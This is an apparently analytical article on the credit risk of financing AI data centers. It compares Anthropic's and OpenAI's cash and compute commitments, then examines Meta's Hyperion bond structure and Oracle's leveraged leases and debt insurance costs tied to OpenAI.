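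The loss ratio improved only because revenue grew faster than costs in percentage terms. In dollars, costs rose by $4.1 billion, from about $16.8 billion to $20.9 billion, while revenue rose by $3.3 billion. If both kept growing by these dollar amounts each quarter, OpenAI would never break even.

Cash burn is the amount by which a company's cash falls before it raises new money, which is different from its operating loss. OpenAI now expects to burn $45 billion in 2026, up from a February forecast of $25 billion. The projection for 2027 is $40 billion, a figure that EconoTimes' *OpenAI Revenue Projection Reaches $105 Billion by 2027* (2026) describes as unverified.

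### Cash, debt and new capital

Tully reads the October filing as showing that Anthropic had $122 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June. Mowshowitz puts its funds at $131 billion. In November, Anthropic received $91.6 billion from its initial public offering (IPO), the first sale of its shares to the public, and $26.0 billion from a private sale to seven companies (Anthropic 2026). Adding these to the lower figure, which is safer for a credit assessment, gives about $240 billion before fees.

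The private buyers included Broadcom, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, all of which sell chips or computing, so some of their $26 billion will probably come back to them as revenue. Anthropic already has this cash, so lenders have no reason to value it less than any other. But they should be more careful about counting on a second round from the same buyers, whose own profits would suffer if demand for AI fell.

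Anthropic can also sell more shares at today's price without diluting existing shareholders much. Its IPO price of $83 per share was above the range it had first proposed and valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to Oreskovic (2026), in *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*. On December 4 the shares traded 45 percent higher, which valued the company at about $2.2 trillion. At that value, it could raise $50 billion by selling new shares equal to little more than 2 percent of the total. A large fall in the price would make this harder, and the price would probably fall if revenue disappointed.

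The largest financing agreement that Anthropic disclosed is with Broadcom, which will accept up to $42 billion in notes in place of rent for chips. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, explains that Anthropic adds the interest to the debt each quarter instead of paying it in cash. This saves cash now, but a $1 billion note would grow to about $1.56 billion in five years. Google has also agreed to provide money, but it can make $30 billion of this depend on revenue targets, so Anthropic is least likely to receive that money when its revenue falls short and it needs the money most.

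OpenAI had more than $130 billion "on its balance sheet" at the end of September. Press accounts do not define the phrase, but it probably means cash and investments. In June the lab had no debt and was spending only $46 million a quarter on long-lived assets (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI's light balance sheet faces a hard IPO look*). It could therefore borrow without first repaying existing lenders. But having no debt is less reassuring than it would be at an ordinary company, because a take-or-pay contract for computing commits OpenAI to fixed payments, much as a loan would.

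Investors have become more reluctant to fund OpenAI. The company cut the target for its current funding round from $30 billion to $20 billion, and the valuation it sought from $1.4 trillion to $1.25 trillion, but was still struggling to complete the round in early December. Even if the round succeeds, $20 billion would cover only about five months of cash burn at the 2026 rate. An IPO could raise far more. Sarah Friar, the chief financial officer, told staff in August that OpenAI would list in 2027, or sooner if growth held up (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says*), but growth has since stalled.

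### The bill for computing

As of its November 10 filing, Anthropic had committed to $900.9 billion in purchases and leases, nearly all for computing. The yearly averages below are calculated from the amounts for three periods in EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026).

| Period | Anthropic's commitments | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | $70.7 billion | $71 billion |
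| October 2027 to December 2030 | $380.9 billion | $117 billion |
| 2031 to 2045 | $449.3 billion | $30 billion |

The filing gives no total for calendar year 2027, but the table allows an estimate. Nine months at the first rate and three months at the second come to $82 billion. If payments instead grow by 5.9 percent every quarter, which fits both totals, the estimate is $75 billion. The calculations below use $82 billion, the more cautious figure.

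Anthropic may be able to avoid some of these payments. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026) reports that $213.8 billion of the total Anthropic disclosed a week earlier carries conditions or termination rights. One contract with SpaceX costs $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, but either side can cancel it on 90 days' notice, according to SpaceX's prospectus, cited in capefearadvisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. A right to cancel reduces the risk to Anthropic's other creditors but makes the contract much weaker security for a loan. Tully calculates that Anthropic cannot cancel $441 billion, or 70 percent, of the seven large contracts he examined.

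The total could also be too low. Anthropic estimates that it will pay another $150 billion to $175 billion for computing outside the stated commitments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). If much of this fell due before 2031, payments in the heaviest years would be considerably larger.

OpenAI's commitments are harder to determine. The company gave investors a target of $600 billion in February and a figure of $856 billion in July, according to *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026). By December, Radar Digital put its commitments at $750 billion through 2030. These figures may not measure the same thing, because a target can include computing that OpenAI has not yet ordered.

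OpenAI projects revenue of $105 billion and a cash burn of $40 billion in 2027, which implies total spending of about $145 billion, including staff. But spreading $750 billion evenly over the four years from 2027 would require $188 billion a year for computing alone. Most of the payments must therefore come later, unless the total includes plans that OpenAI can still change. If OpenAI spends $100 billion on computing in 2027, its payments would have to rise 44 percent a year, to about $299 billion in 2030, to total $750 billion over the four years.

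### Whether 2027 leaves a gap

To compare Anthropic's commitments with its income, a lender needs to know how much revenue is available for computing. In the first half of 2026 that was $10.6 billion, or 65 percent of revenue. This is the $8.945 billion the company spent on computing plus its adjusted operating income of $1.62 billion, which leaves out share-based pay and other non-cash items. The other 35 percent of revenue went to staff, sales and other expenses.

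If Anthropic's revenue in 2027 matched October's run rate of $81 billion, it would have about $53 billion for computing but owe $82 billion, leaving a gap of $29 billion. Revenue would have to reach $126 billion, 56 percent above that run rate, to close the gap. Short-term rentals could widen it by $20 billion if they continued at the third quarter's level on top of the signed contracts.

OpenAI expects to spend $40 billion more than it takes in next year, even if it meets its revenue forecast. If revenue stayed at $50 billion and it still spent $145 billion, the gap would be $95 billion. It would start the year with about $119 billion in cash, assuming that it burns a quarter of this year's $45 billion between October and December.

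| In 2027, if revenue stays at the latest run rate | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $81 billion | $50 billion |
| Spending | $110 billion | $145 billion |
| Gap | $29 billion | $95 billion |
| Funds at the start of the year | $240 billion | $119 billion |
| Funds at the end of the year | $211 billion | $24 billion |

Savings would cover the gap between spending and income at both labs, but what OpenAI had left at the end of the year would cover only about three more months. The comparison is somewhat unfair to OpenAI because its $145 billion in spending is a plan made for a year of very fast growth, while Anthropic's $110 billion consists of signed computing contracts plus other costs, estimated at their recent share of revenue. A lab whose sales had stalled would hire fewer people and order less computing than a plan for fast growth calls for.

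How much OpenAI could save depends on how binding its spending commitments are. Its costs in the third quarter were equivalent to about $84 billion a year. If it could hold them there with revenue of $50 billion, it would burn $34 billion a year, and $119 billion would last three and a half years. If it had to spend the full $145 billion a year, the same money would last 15 months. Lenders would need to see OpenAI's payment schedule to know which case is closer to the truth.

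### How far growth could fall short

A single year is too short a test for Anthropic, because its savings alone are almost three times its 2027 commitments. The harder years come later. From the start of 2027 to the end of 2030 it has committed to pay about $435 billion. Existing funds cover $240 billion, which leaves $195 billion to come from operations. With 65 cents of each dollar available for computing:

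revenue needed over four years = $195 billion / 0.65 = $300 billion

That is an average of $75 billion a year, 7 percent less than October's run rate. Anthropic could therefore pay for what it has ordered through 2030 even if its revenue stopped growing, though it would have almost nothing left. But at the third quarter's rate of $68 billion a year, it would fall about $19 billion short, and the shortfall would appear in 2030.

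The result also depends on Anthropic ordering no more computing and on its other costs staying at 35 percent of revenue. If another $150 billion in payments came due by 2030, Anthropic would need $531 billion of revenue over the four years. Its revenue would have to grow about 21 percent a year from $81 billion. That is slow by Anthropic's standards, but few companies of that size sustain it for four years.

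OpenAI easily passes the test for 2027. Its $119 billion exceeds the planned cash burn by $79 billion, so revenue could be as low as $26 billion, instead of the forecast $105 billion, before the money ran out. That would be a quarter less than its revenue in 2026.

OpenAI has a much smaller margin for error over two years. If it spent $145 billion in both 2027 and 2028, it would need $290 billion, of which $171 billion would have to come from revenue after it used its savings. Revenue would have to grow about 77 percent a year from 2026, to $62 billion and then $109 billion. OpenAI forecasts 200 percent growth for 2027, so it could fall far short of its forecast and still have enough money to last until the end of 2028. But if spending rose to $200 billion in the second year, as its contracts may require, revenue would have to more than double each year.

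OpenAI would need new money even if everything went as forecast. The July presentation projected a total cash burn of $278 billion. OpenAI had already spent some of that and had $130 billion in hand at the end of September, so it would have to raise roughly $100 billion to $150 billion more. It could get this from an IPO, from loans, or from suppliers that want to keep a large customer. It could also ask to delay or reduce its payments for computing, but that would pass the problem to the cloud companies and landlords that have borrowed against those payments.

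### How a lender might weigh the two labs

Fast growth and large share sales have made both labs better able to pay than they were at the start of 2026. Money from shareholders especially helps creditors, because a company never has to pay it back. Anthropic's November sales alone exceed its computing commitments for all of 2027. In March, before Anthropic had raised this money, Van Nieuwerburgh judged that the labs could not support large financings on their own. That judgment now looks less convincing for Anthropic than for OpenAI.

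One reason for pessimism is the labs' short financial history. Anthropic's quarterly revenue was below $1.4 billion as recently as September 2025, and neither lab has sold AI on this scale through a recession. Most of the revenue meant to pay for the contracts does not exist yet. Anthropic says in its filing that its ability to meet the commitments depends on gaining customers and revenue. Competition could also push prices down, and the fixed payments would then take up a larger share of revenue.

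Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in December 2025 that the company tries to limit this danger by planning around a low-growth scenario near the 10th percentile, meaning that it expects to do better nine times out of ten. EconoTimes also reports that he accepts some risk because customers would go to competitors if Anthropic had too little capacity. The policy fits the arithmetic above, but it depends on the company's forecast of its own growth, which outsiders cannot check.

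Shareholders will have little power to make Anthropic more cautious. A company that the founders own holds a single share with 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters, according to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), and a separate trust elects most of the directors. Lenders who want limits on new commitments will have to write them into their own contracts. They will at least be able to follow Anthropic's finances, because a listed company has to publish its accounts every quarter, a protection OpenAI's creditors do not yet have.

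For Anthropic, the interest rate on the Broadcom notes is a rough substitute for a public credit rating, which neither lab had in March. Assuming an illustrative safe interest rate of 4 percent, a 9 percent note pays a spread of 5 points, a little less than the 6.2-point average that Aldasoro and colleagues found for AI-related firms. The comparison is imperfect because Broadcom also profits from the chips and agreed to the terms in March, when Anthropic had far less cash. A new lender might well accept a lower rate today.

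On current figures, Anthropic is clearly the better credit risk. It roughly covers its costs, has about twice OpenAI's funds, and can sell shares on the public market, where they are currently highly valued. OpenAI has a broader mix of customers and had no debt in June, but it needs new capital to carry out its plans, and investors have recently been reluctant to provide it.

Even Anthropic's advantage may not last through a 15-year data center lease, which would run until 2043 if it began in 2028. Anthropic will have spent the cash from November long before then, and almost half of its commitments, $449 billion, fall due after 2030. Lenders to such a project will depend on revenue from models that Anthropic has not yet built, unless a financially stronger firm has promised to pay in its place.

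## Meta's Hyperion data center, a project with a highly rated tenant

Meta is building Hyperion, a campus in Richland Parish, Louisiana, and will be its only tenant. Meta has an AA- rating from S&P, and its credit is much stronger than that of OpenAI or Anthropic. Neither lab is involved in the project, but Van Nieuwerburgh uses it as his main example, and it is a good benchmark for contracts with weaker payers. Hyperion's lenders accepted very high leverage and a tenant that can leave every four years because Meta promised to cover most of their potential losses.

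### The joint venture and its bonds

Meta began construction in December 2024 as the sole owner. In October 2025 it sold 80 percent of the project for about $2.5 billion to funds managed by Blue Owl Capital, a private credit firm, and kept the rest. The joint venture, named Beignet, then sold $27.3 billion of bonds. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Data Centers*, a March slide presentation, puts its assets at $30.425 billion, which makes the project's leverage 90 percent. Meta's own leverage at the end of 2025 was 25 percent, using the book value of its equity.

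The owners' stake is the remaining $3.125 billion, of which Blue Owl's funds paid $2.5 billion, or 80 percent. The project's assets probably include few or none of the chips, in which case the lenders are not directly exposed to the chips' fast decline in value. At Van Nieuwerburgh's benchmark prices, the buildings and power equipment for Hyperion's 2.06 gigawatts would cost about $27 billion, and the computer equipment another $58 billion.

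S&P rated the bonds A+, one notch below Meta, and no other agency rated them. The bonds pay 6.58 percent interest, and Beignet will repay the principal gradually until 2049. PIMCO bought nearly $18 billion of them. BlackRock, another large investment firm, bought more than $3 billion, according to Fortune's *Meta's $27 billion bet turns AI compute into Wall Street's hottest new investment* (2025).

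Van Nieuwerburgh calculates that the bonds yielded 1.2 percentage points more than Meta's ordinary debt, which adds $5.7 billion of interest over their life. Meta will pay this extra interest through its rent. In *Study: META & Blue Owl JV*, the blogger findvalue23 estimates $6.5 billion from a gap of 1 percentage point, but does not account for the bonds' gradual repayment.

Meta may have paid more than the risk required. The bonds' price soon rose from $100 to $110, which cut their yield to 5.68 percent. Part of the original premium probably compensated buyers for inconvenience, since only certain investors may buy the bonds, the main bond indexes exclude them, and Beignet does not have to file annual accounts with the Securities and Exchange Commission. PREA Quarterly's *Where Are They Now?* (2026) finds that investors price the bonds more like U.S. government debt than like AI debt.

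### The leases and the residual value guarantee

Meta has signed five successive four-year leases, which run from 2029, when the campus should open, to 2049. At each renewal date, it can give up all or part of the campus. A generation of chips lasts about four years, so Meta can decide whether to keep the space at about the time it would need to buy new computers.

Lenders who will not be fully repaid until 2049 need more than a four-year lease. Meta therefore also gave a residual value guarantee. If it leaves, the property goes up for sale, and Meta owes:

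payment = max(0, guaranteed minimum value − sale price)

The contract sets the guaranteed values high enough that the sale proceeds and Meta's payment would together pay off the bonds. findvalue23 describes the payment as capped and limited to the first 16 years. If those years start in 2029, they end in 2045, the last date on which Meta can leave.

The table shows roughly how the guarantee works. It assumes that Beignet makes equal yearly payments on its debt over the 20 years, that the guaranteed value always equals the debt still owed, and that the campus sells for $12 billion.

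| Meta leaves in | Debt still owed | Debt as a share of the project's original value | Meta's payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2033 | $24.2 billion | 80% | $12.2 billion |
| 2037 | $20.3 billion | 67% | $8.3 billion |
| 2041 | $15.1 billion | 50% | $3.1 billion |
| 2045 | $8.5 billion | 28% | $0 |

Lenders need the guarantee most in 2033. Without it, repaying them would require selling the campus for 80 percent of its original value just after its only tenant had left. That price would be hard to get in a slump, and Van Nieuwerburgh notes that developers often build data centers for one user, so converting them for another is costly. By 2045, even a poor sale would repay the debt.

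Meta also bears the risk of delays and cost overruns during construction, so lenders depend on Meta even before it pays any rent. They have no direct claim on Meta for the bonds and rely instead on what Meta owes under the leases and guarantees.

### Why neither promise appears on Meta's balance sheet at first

Beignet's debt stays off Meta's balance sheet because Meta owns only a minority of the venture, according to Xu. The leases and the guarantee are Meta's own obligations, but American accounting rules let it leave most of them out for now. Van Nieuwerburgh explains that Meta has to account for the first four-year lease but can leave out the later ones as long as renewal is less than 70 percent likely. Meta can also leave out the guarantee as long as a payment is not "probable", for which Xu reports the same 70 percent threshold.

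Suppose there is a 60 percent chance Meta will renew in 2033 and a 40 percent chance it will leave. Neither outcome reaches 70 percent, so Meta records neither, although one must happen. The same is true for any chance of renewal between 30 and 70 percent. Van Nieuwerburgh calls this gap a "probability vacuum".

Under the table's assumptions, renewing the whole campus in 2033 would commit Meta to more than $11 billion in rent over the following four years, while leaving would cost it $12.2 billion. Neither amount would appear on Meta's balance sheet until it renewed or the guarantee came due.

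Van Nieuwerburgh's March draft describes one of the two liabilities as "certain to materialize". That is slightly too strong, because Meta would owe nothing if it left and the campus sold for more than the guaranteed value. However, Meta is most likely to leave when demand for data centers is weak, which would make a high sale price unlikely.

In the Brookings podcast, he said that Meta had followed the accounting rules but that the rules need review. He suggested that the Financial Accounting Standards Board, which writes them, could change when companies must record such promises, and that the Securities and Exchange Commission could require fuller disclosure than a footnote.

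The accounting also affects how lenders see Meta's own credit. According to Van Nieuwerburgh, S&P followed Meta's accounting and left both promises out of its adjusted measure of Meta's debt. The bonds' A+ rating therefore depends on Meta's rating, which is based on a debt figure that omits Meta's promises to support the bonds. One project of this size could hardly change the rating of a company worth $1.64 trillion in February, but many might. Meta has already made a similar deal for a campus in El Paso, Texas, where it also owns 20 percent. Schmedders (2026), in *AI's financial engineering could turn a tech bust into a credit crisis*, puts that project's bonds at about $12.5 billion.

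Van Nieuwerburgh thinks Meta accepts the higher interest cost because investors value it like a fast-growing software company, and might value it less if it carried the debts of an infrastructure company. The extra $5.7 billion is about 0.35 percent of Meta's February market value, so even a small benefit to the share price would cover it. But there may be no benefit, because careful investors can find the commitments in the footnotes.

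### How much the project can lose

A 10 percent fall in the value of Hyperion's assets would remove almost all of the owners' equity. The assets would be worth $27.38 billion against debt of $27.3 billion, and the owners' $3.1 billion stake would shrink to about $80 million. At 70 percent leverage, a 30 percent fall would have the same effect.

Lenders would not lose anything at that point, because Meta would still owe its rent and Beignet would not have to sell. The lower value would matter to lenders only if Meta left or stopped paying, and if Meta left, the guarantee should cover the loss.

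Whether Beignet can pay its lenders each year depends on its cash flow. Published accounts of the paper give slightly different debt service coverage ratios. Xu reports about 1.15, while Schmedders, a finance professor at IMD Business School, reports $1.12 of cash for every $1 due. The fall in cash flow that the project can absorb is:

- at 1.15: 1 − 1/1.15 = 13 percent
- at 1.12: 1 − 1/1.12 = 11 percent

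Each cushion is about half the 23 percent in the earlier $1 billion example. A decline in cash flow would hurt the owners long before it hurt the lenders. If the ratio started at 1.15 and cash flow fell 10 percent, the lenders would still be paid in full, but the cash left for the owners would fall by 77 percent.

A ratio this low would not justify an A+ rating by itself, since it barely exceeds S&P's minimum of 1.10 for starting out in the BBB range. Hyperion's higher rating comes from Meta's credit and can fall with it. Schmedders points out that S&P has given a negative outlook to Meta and to the Hyperion and El Paso debt that depends on Meta.

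The thin cushion is reasonable if Meta pays a steady rent for the whole campus. But if Meta gave up a fifth of the campus, rent would fall by roughly 20 percent, more than the cushion could absorb. The proceeds from selling that part, together with Meta's guarantee payment, would then have to repay about a fifth of the debt so that the remaining rent could cover the rest.

### The same contract with an unrated tenant

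If a lab with no credit rating signed the same leases and guarantee for the same campus, the first effect would be less certain rent payments. Meta can pay the rent from advertising revenue even if its AI products fail, while a lab would depend mostly on selling AI.

The guarantee would lose even more of its value. A lab would be most likely to leave if demand for its models had fallen, and weak demand for AI would also reduce the price of the campus. The lab would therefore owe the largest payment when it was least able to pay. If it left in 2033 and could pay nothing, lenders in the table's example would recover $12 billion of the $24.2 billion they were owed.

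Even without a rating, Anthropic could cover $12.2 billion today with about 5 percent of its roughly $240 billion in funds. But the tenant could not leave for more than six years, and Anthropic has already committed more than its total funds to computing through 2030. Lenders would rely on its finances in 2033, which nobody can predict with confidence.

The tenant's right to leave is also much riskier for lenders when the guarantee is weak. Meta's lenders should be repaid whether Meta stays or leaves. A lab's lenders could count on only four years of rent to support a 20-year bond, and would then depend on the lab renewing its lease. Even a lab that could afford the yearly rent might be unable to make a guarantee payment about four times as large.

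The project would also lose its A+ rating, because the tenant's credit limits the project's rating. Many investors are allowed to buy only investment-grade debt, and the remaining buyers would ask for more interest. Cape Fear Advisors (2026) found in *What Closed, and What Is Still Waiting* that loans for AI equipment backed by a contract with Meta cost 7 percent this year. Loans to the energy and data center developer Fermi, secured by the equipment itself, cost between 12.3 and 16.9 percent. Equipment loans are shorter than Hyperion's bonds, so these rates are only a rough guide to what a lab's landlord would pay.

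If lenders wanted an illustrative 9 percent interest, the $27.3 billion debt would cost $3.0 billion a year in equal payments over 20 years, up from $2.5 billion at Hyperion's actual rate. At a coverage ratio of 1.15, Hyperion's cash flow would be about $2.9 billion a year, so the project could not pay its lenders in full even if the lab never missed a rent payment.

To restore the ratio of 1.15 at the same rent, the project would have to cut its debt to $22.8 billion, or 75 percent of its assets, and its owners would have to invest $7.7 billion instead of $3.1 billion. If lenders also wanted a higher ratio of 1.60, S&P's minimum for investment grade at higher levels of operating risk, the debt could be only $16.4 billion, or 54 percent of assets.

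Lenders already make a similar distinction between customers. *CoreWeave* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) describes a loan to that cloud company on which lenders advance 90 percent against one class of customer contract, reportedly Microsoft's, and 75 percent against the next, reportedly OpenAI's.

The tenant's promise to cover construction costs would be weaker too. If the lab ran out of money in 2028, lenders might have an unfinished campus and no one obliged to complete it. Repayment of their bonds would then depend on the sale price of a building that had never earned rent.

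Analysts can therefore be confident about Hyperion and still worry about other projects. In *Meta is building a massive data center*, Dhaval Shah of S&P told Wong and Woods (2025) that he did not expect Hyperion's investors to lose money even if the project went badly. Paul Kedrosky told them that trouble could soon lead to defaults at "some of the more suspect centers", even if Hyperion's bondholders were safe.

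## OpenAI's contract with Oracle, where a cloud company stands between the lab and the lenders

Oracle rents data centers from developers, installs chips in them and sells the computing power to OpenAI. The developers' lenders depend on Oracle's rent, just as Hyperion's lenders depend on Meta's. But Meta can pay from its advertising business, while Oracle has much more debt and needs OpenAI's payments to cover a large part of what it owes. Investors now treat Oracle's debt as risky, which weakens the protection Oracle gives the developers' lenders.

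### The size and timing of the contract

In September 2025, Cyprus Mail (2025) reported that OpenAI had agreed to buy about $300 billion of computing power from Oracle over roughly five years, or about $60 billion a year. According to press reports at the time, the contract would start in 2027. That fits Oracle's forecast that month that its cloud infrastructure revenue would more than double, from $32 billion in the fiscal year ending in May 2027 to $73 billion in the next.

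The contract still seems to be about the same size. Oracle's backlog, the contracted revenue it has not yet earned, was $638 billion at the end of May 2026. S&P attributes roughly half of that to OpenAI, according to PPC Land, which would be about $319 billion. By September the backlog was $664 billion (Oracle, 2026). *AI Patient Zero* (Dubitsky, 2026) puts OpenAI's share of that total at about 45 percent, or $299 billion.

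Oracle has become more careful with newer contracts. S&P notes that recent ones require customers to pay part of the price in advance, and Oracle said that the $30 billion of AI contracts it signed over the summer would not require it to raise more capital. A customer that prepays helps pay for the chips, so Oracle loses less if the customer later fails.

### Who owes the rent

At a campus in Michigan, OpenAI is the intended user and Oracle is the tenant. The developer, Related Digital, put the site into a project company called RD Michigan Property Owner, which has issued $14 billion of debt. The investors in that debt have no contract with OpenAI. They depend on the project company, which depends on Oracle's rent. Ranganathan reports in *Analysis-Oracle Corp goes for high-stakes ratings gamble in AI strategy* that the project's funding is explicitly linked to Oracle's credit rating.

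If OpenAI stopped paying, Oracle would still owe the rent, which protects the landlords' lenders. S&P warns that Oracle might be unable to exit its leases or have to find new customers on worse terms.

Oracle took on most of these leases soon after it signed the OpenAI contract. CreditSights' *Oracle Lease Commits* shows that its commitments under leases that had not yet begun rose from $100 billion to $248 billion in the three months to November 2025. They reached $260 billion by May 2026. CFi.CN's *Oracle AI烧钱债务危机警报 CDS飙至历史高位* (2026), a Chinese market report, gives $288 billion as the latest figure.

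### The years that OpenAI's contract does not cover

Oracle's leases generally run for 15 to 19 years, according to the company filing that TechRadar quotes, but OpenAI has committed to only about five years. Andrew Chang, S&P's analyst for Oracle, told Ranganathan that this mismatch is an "absolutely key risk", because demand for AI has to stay at least as strong for years for Oracle to keep paying its landlords.

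The table applies these lengths to the $14 billion of Michigan debt. It assumes that OpenAI's five-year contract and Oracle's lease begin on the same day, that rent is the same every year, and that the project company repays its debt in equal yearly payments over the lease, at an illustrative interest rate of 7 percent.

| Length of Oracle's lease | Years left after OpenAI's contract | Share of rent still to come | Debt still owed |
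|---|---|---|---|
| 15 years | 10 | 67% | $10.8 billion |
| 17 years | 12 | 71% | $11.4 billion |
| 19 years | 14 | 74% | $11.8 billion |

Even if OpenAI pays every bill on time, more than three-quarters of the debt would still be unpaid when its commitment ends. Early payments on such a loan go mostly to interest, so the debt shrinks proportionally more slowly than the time left to repay it.

Oracle would then need a new contract with OpenAI or another customer. It would probably also need new chips, because the first set would be about five years old. At the prices in Van Nieuwerburgh's March draft, equipment for a one-gigawatt site costs $28 billion. A lender who counts on Oracle to find a new customer is therefore also counting on it to afford another large investment in the early 2030s.

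Oracle's leases total $260 billion, or $15.3 billion a year if spread evenly over 17 years. If half of the leased space serves OpenAI, in line with its share of the backlog, the rent for that half is about $7.6 billion a year. Oracle would owe $92 billion for that half over the 12 years after OpenAI's contract ends.

The contract might leave Oracle enough to pay the $92 billion in later rent. In July 2025, Oracle and OpenAI planned to develop up to 4.5 gigawatts of capacity. If the $300 billion pays for all of it, the equipment would cost about $126 billion and five years of rent another $38 billion. Oracle would have $136 billion left for electricity, staff, interest and profit. Whether $92 billion of that could go to later rent depends on costs Oracle has not published in detail, and S&P describes the economics of the business as opaque.

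An early default would be much worse. Suppose OpenAI paid $60 billion a year for two years and then stopped. Oracle would have received $120 billion but spent about $141 billion on equipment and rent, before paying for electricity or interest. It could resell the capacity, but other computing companies would probably be losing business at the same time. Payments will probably start below $60 billion a year and rise as sites open, in which case Oracle would have received even less.

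Oracle could still pay the landlords for some time. Its reported debt of $129.5 billion is about 4.3 times its EBITDA (earnings before interest, taxes, depreciation and amortization), which implies EBITDA of about $30 billion a year. Rent of $7.6 billion would take a quarter of that, and interest on its debt, at an illustrative 5 percent, would take another $6.5 billion. Oracle also has to repay or replace old debt, and the greater danger is that investors might refuse to lend to it after it had lost its largest customer.

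### How the rating agencies judge Oracle

As soon as the contract became public in September 2025, Moody's analysts wrote that "counterparty risk is always a key consideration in any type of project financing," especially where one customer brings in much of the revenue. Two months earlier, Moody's had changed its outlook on Oracle from stable to negative, partly because Oracle relied on large commitments from a few AI companies.

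On July 9, 2026, S&P cut Oracle's rating from BBB to BBB-, the lowest investment-grade rating, with a stable outlook. The Decoder's *S&P Global sees OpenAI as a "key credit risk" for Oracle* reports that S&P considers Oracle more exposed than Amazon, Google or Microsoft, which could use spare capacity for their own work. S&P also admitted underestimating how much Oracle would have to invest. It had expected capital expenditure of $60 billion in the fiscal year ending May 2027, but Oracle now plans $90 to $95 billion, of which customers should repay up to $25 billion.

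Moody's and Fitch each rate Oracle one notch higher than S&P does. Moody's confirmed its Baa2 rating on November 2 and kept the negative outlook, according to Eastmoney's *穆迪确认甲骨文“Baa2”高级无担保债务评级 维持负面展望* (2026). Fitch's rating was BBB in August.

Oracle has little room before another downgrade. S&P expects Oracle's debt to peak at 4.4 times EBITDA and says it could cut the rating if the ratio stays above 4.5. If debt matched the forecast but EBITDA were just over 2 percent lower, the ratio would reach 4.5. The four other hyperscalers have ratios below 1.

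Critics think the agencies are too generous. Dubitsky calculates that Oracle's real leverage is 9.3 times and argues that its rating should be six notches lower. Koharki (2026), in *S&P kept Oracle investment grade. Its own numbers don't support that call*, also objects to S&P's decision. Much of the dispute is about how to count the leases. Adding all $260 billion to Oracle's reported debt would give a leverage ratio of about 13, but that overstates the burden, because Oracle will pay the rent over many years and the new sites will generate earnings. Leaving the leases out would be just as misleading, because Oracle owes the rent even if the sites earn nothing.

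The agencies also give Oracle credit for raising money from shareholders. It issued $5 billion of preferred shares that will convert into common stock in February, and sold $20 billion of common stock over the summer. S&P expects it to sell more if its rating comes under pressure. But Oracle's shares had fallen 47 percent this year by the start of December, which makes further sales harder.

A downgrade to junk, or below investment grade, would hurt Oracle's own bonds and could also push debt on the sites it leases to junk, because a project's rating is limited by the rating of the company paying for it. Oracle has warned investors that a downgrade could change the terms of its data center leases and raise its borrowing costs. One extra percentage point of interest on the Michigan debt would cost $140 million a year. Bad news about OpenAI could therefore raise Oracle's costs before OpenAI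 missed a payment.

### What it costs to insure Oracle's debt

A credit default swap (CDS) is a contract that works like insurance on a company's debt. The buyer pays a yearly fee, and the seller covers the loss if the company defaults. Traders quote the fee in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point, so insuring $10 million of debt at 100 basis points costs $100,000 a year.

The fee for insuring Oracle's debt for five years reached a record 384.87 basis points on December 4, according to BriefTea's *Oracle debt insurance hits record high as shares slide*, a summary of a Reuters story. Ranganathan gives 215 for Oracle in the summer and about 80 for comparable companies. Dubitsky reports about 300 for Oracle on November 12 and less than 60 a year earlier. The table shows the default probability that a fee implies if lenders lose 60 percent in a default.

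| Five-year credit default swap | Basis points | Yearly cost of insuring $10 million | Implied chance of default within five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle's peers, August 2026 | 80 | $80,000 | 6% |
| Oracle, August 2026 | 215 | $215,000 | 16% |
| Oracle, November 12 | 300 | $300,000 | 22% |
| Oracle, December 4 | 385 | $385,000 | 27% |

As with loan spreads, the true chance of default is probably well below the implied 27 percent. Banks that already hold loans on Oracle's data centers may also be buying the swaps to limit their losses, which would push up the price. Still, the implied probability grew by about two-thirds over four months when no agency changed Oracle's rating.

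OpenAI's sales affect these prices. On December 4, Oracle's shares fell 7.8 percent after reports that OpenAI would miss its revenue target for the quarter by nearly 20 percent, and the price of the swaps rose 21 basis points. Investors were also worried about Oracle's own spending, so OpenAI may not account for the whole change.

The yield on Oracle's bonds due in 2031 reached 8.47 percent on the same day, close to the 9 percent on Anthropic's notes to Broadcom. The two rates come from different months and different kinds of debt, but at these yields Oracle would have little borrowing advantage to pass on to OpenAI.

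### Lenders that have held back

In December 2025 the Financial Times reported that Blue Owl, whose funds own most of Hyperion, had backed out of financing a $10 billion data center that Oracle planned to use for OpenAI. The newspaper attributed the decision to concern about Oracle's spending commitments and growing debt, but Blue Owl told Reuters that Oracle's debt had nothing to do with it. The project was the Michigan campus, which still went on to raise $14 billion of debt.

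Banks appear to have had more trouble with an $18 billion loan for Jupiter, a data center in New Mexico that Oracle will use. Dubitsky cites reports that the loan traded at about 90 cents on the dollar. Banks that arrange a loan this large usually plan to sell most of it to other investors. They would lose $1.8 billion if they sold all of it at 90 cents, and keeping it would leave them less room to lend to the next project.

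The discount also raises the cost of new loans. If the Jupiter loan paid 7 percent interest and had four years to run, a buyer at 90 cents on the dollar would earn just over 10 percent a year, so few investors would make a similar new loan at 7 percent. But 90 cents is still far above the price of a loan that investors expect to default, and the discount could reflect the loan's size as well as doubts about Oracle.

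Oracle's electricity suppliers also have to consider its credit. Wisconsin Watch (2026) reports that Oracle sued Wisconsin's utility regulator over new credit requirements for data center operators, a few weeks before S&P cut Oracle's rating. By May, Oracle had also committed to $13 billion of purchases, mostly for power.

### Oracle's reply

On November 20, Oracle announced it had secured all the money it needs to fulfill its contract with OpenAI. Dina (2026), in *Oracle says its OpenAI contract is fully funded after its $20bn raise*, reports that the company called contrary media reports "incorrect and wrong". Oracle said its campus in Abilene, Texas, where OpenAI trained its Astra-6 model, was nearly complete. Its next gigawatt-scale campus, Shackelford, has all its permits, and Oracle expected to receive the chips there within weeks.

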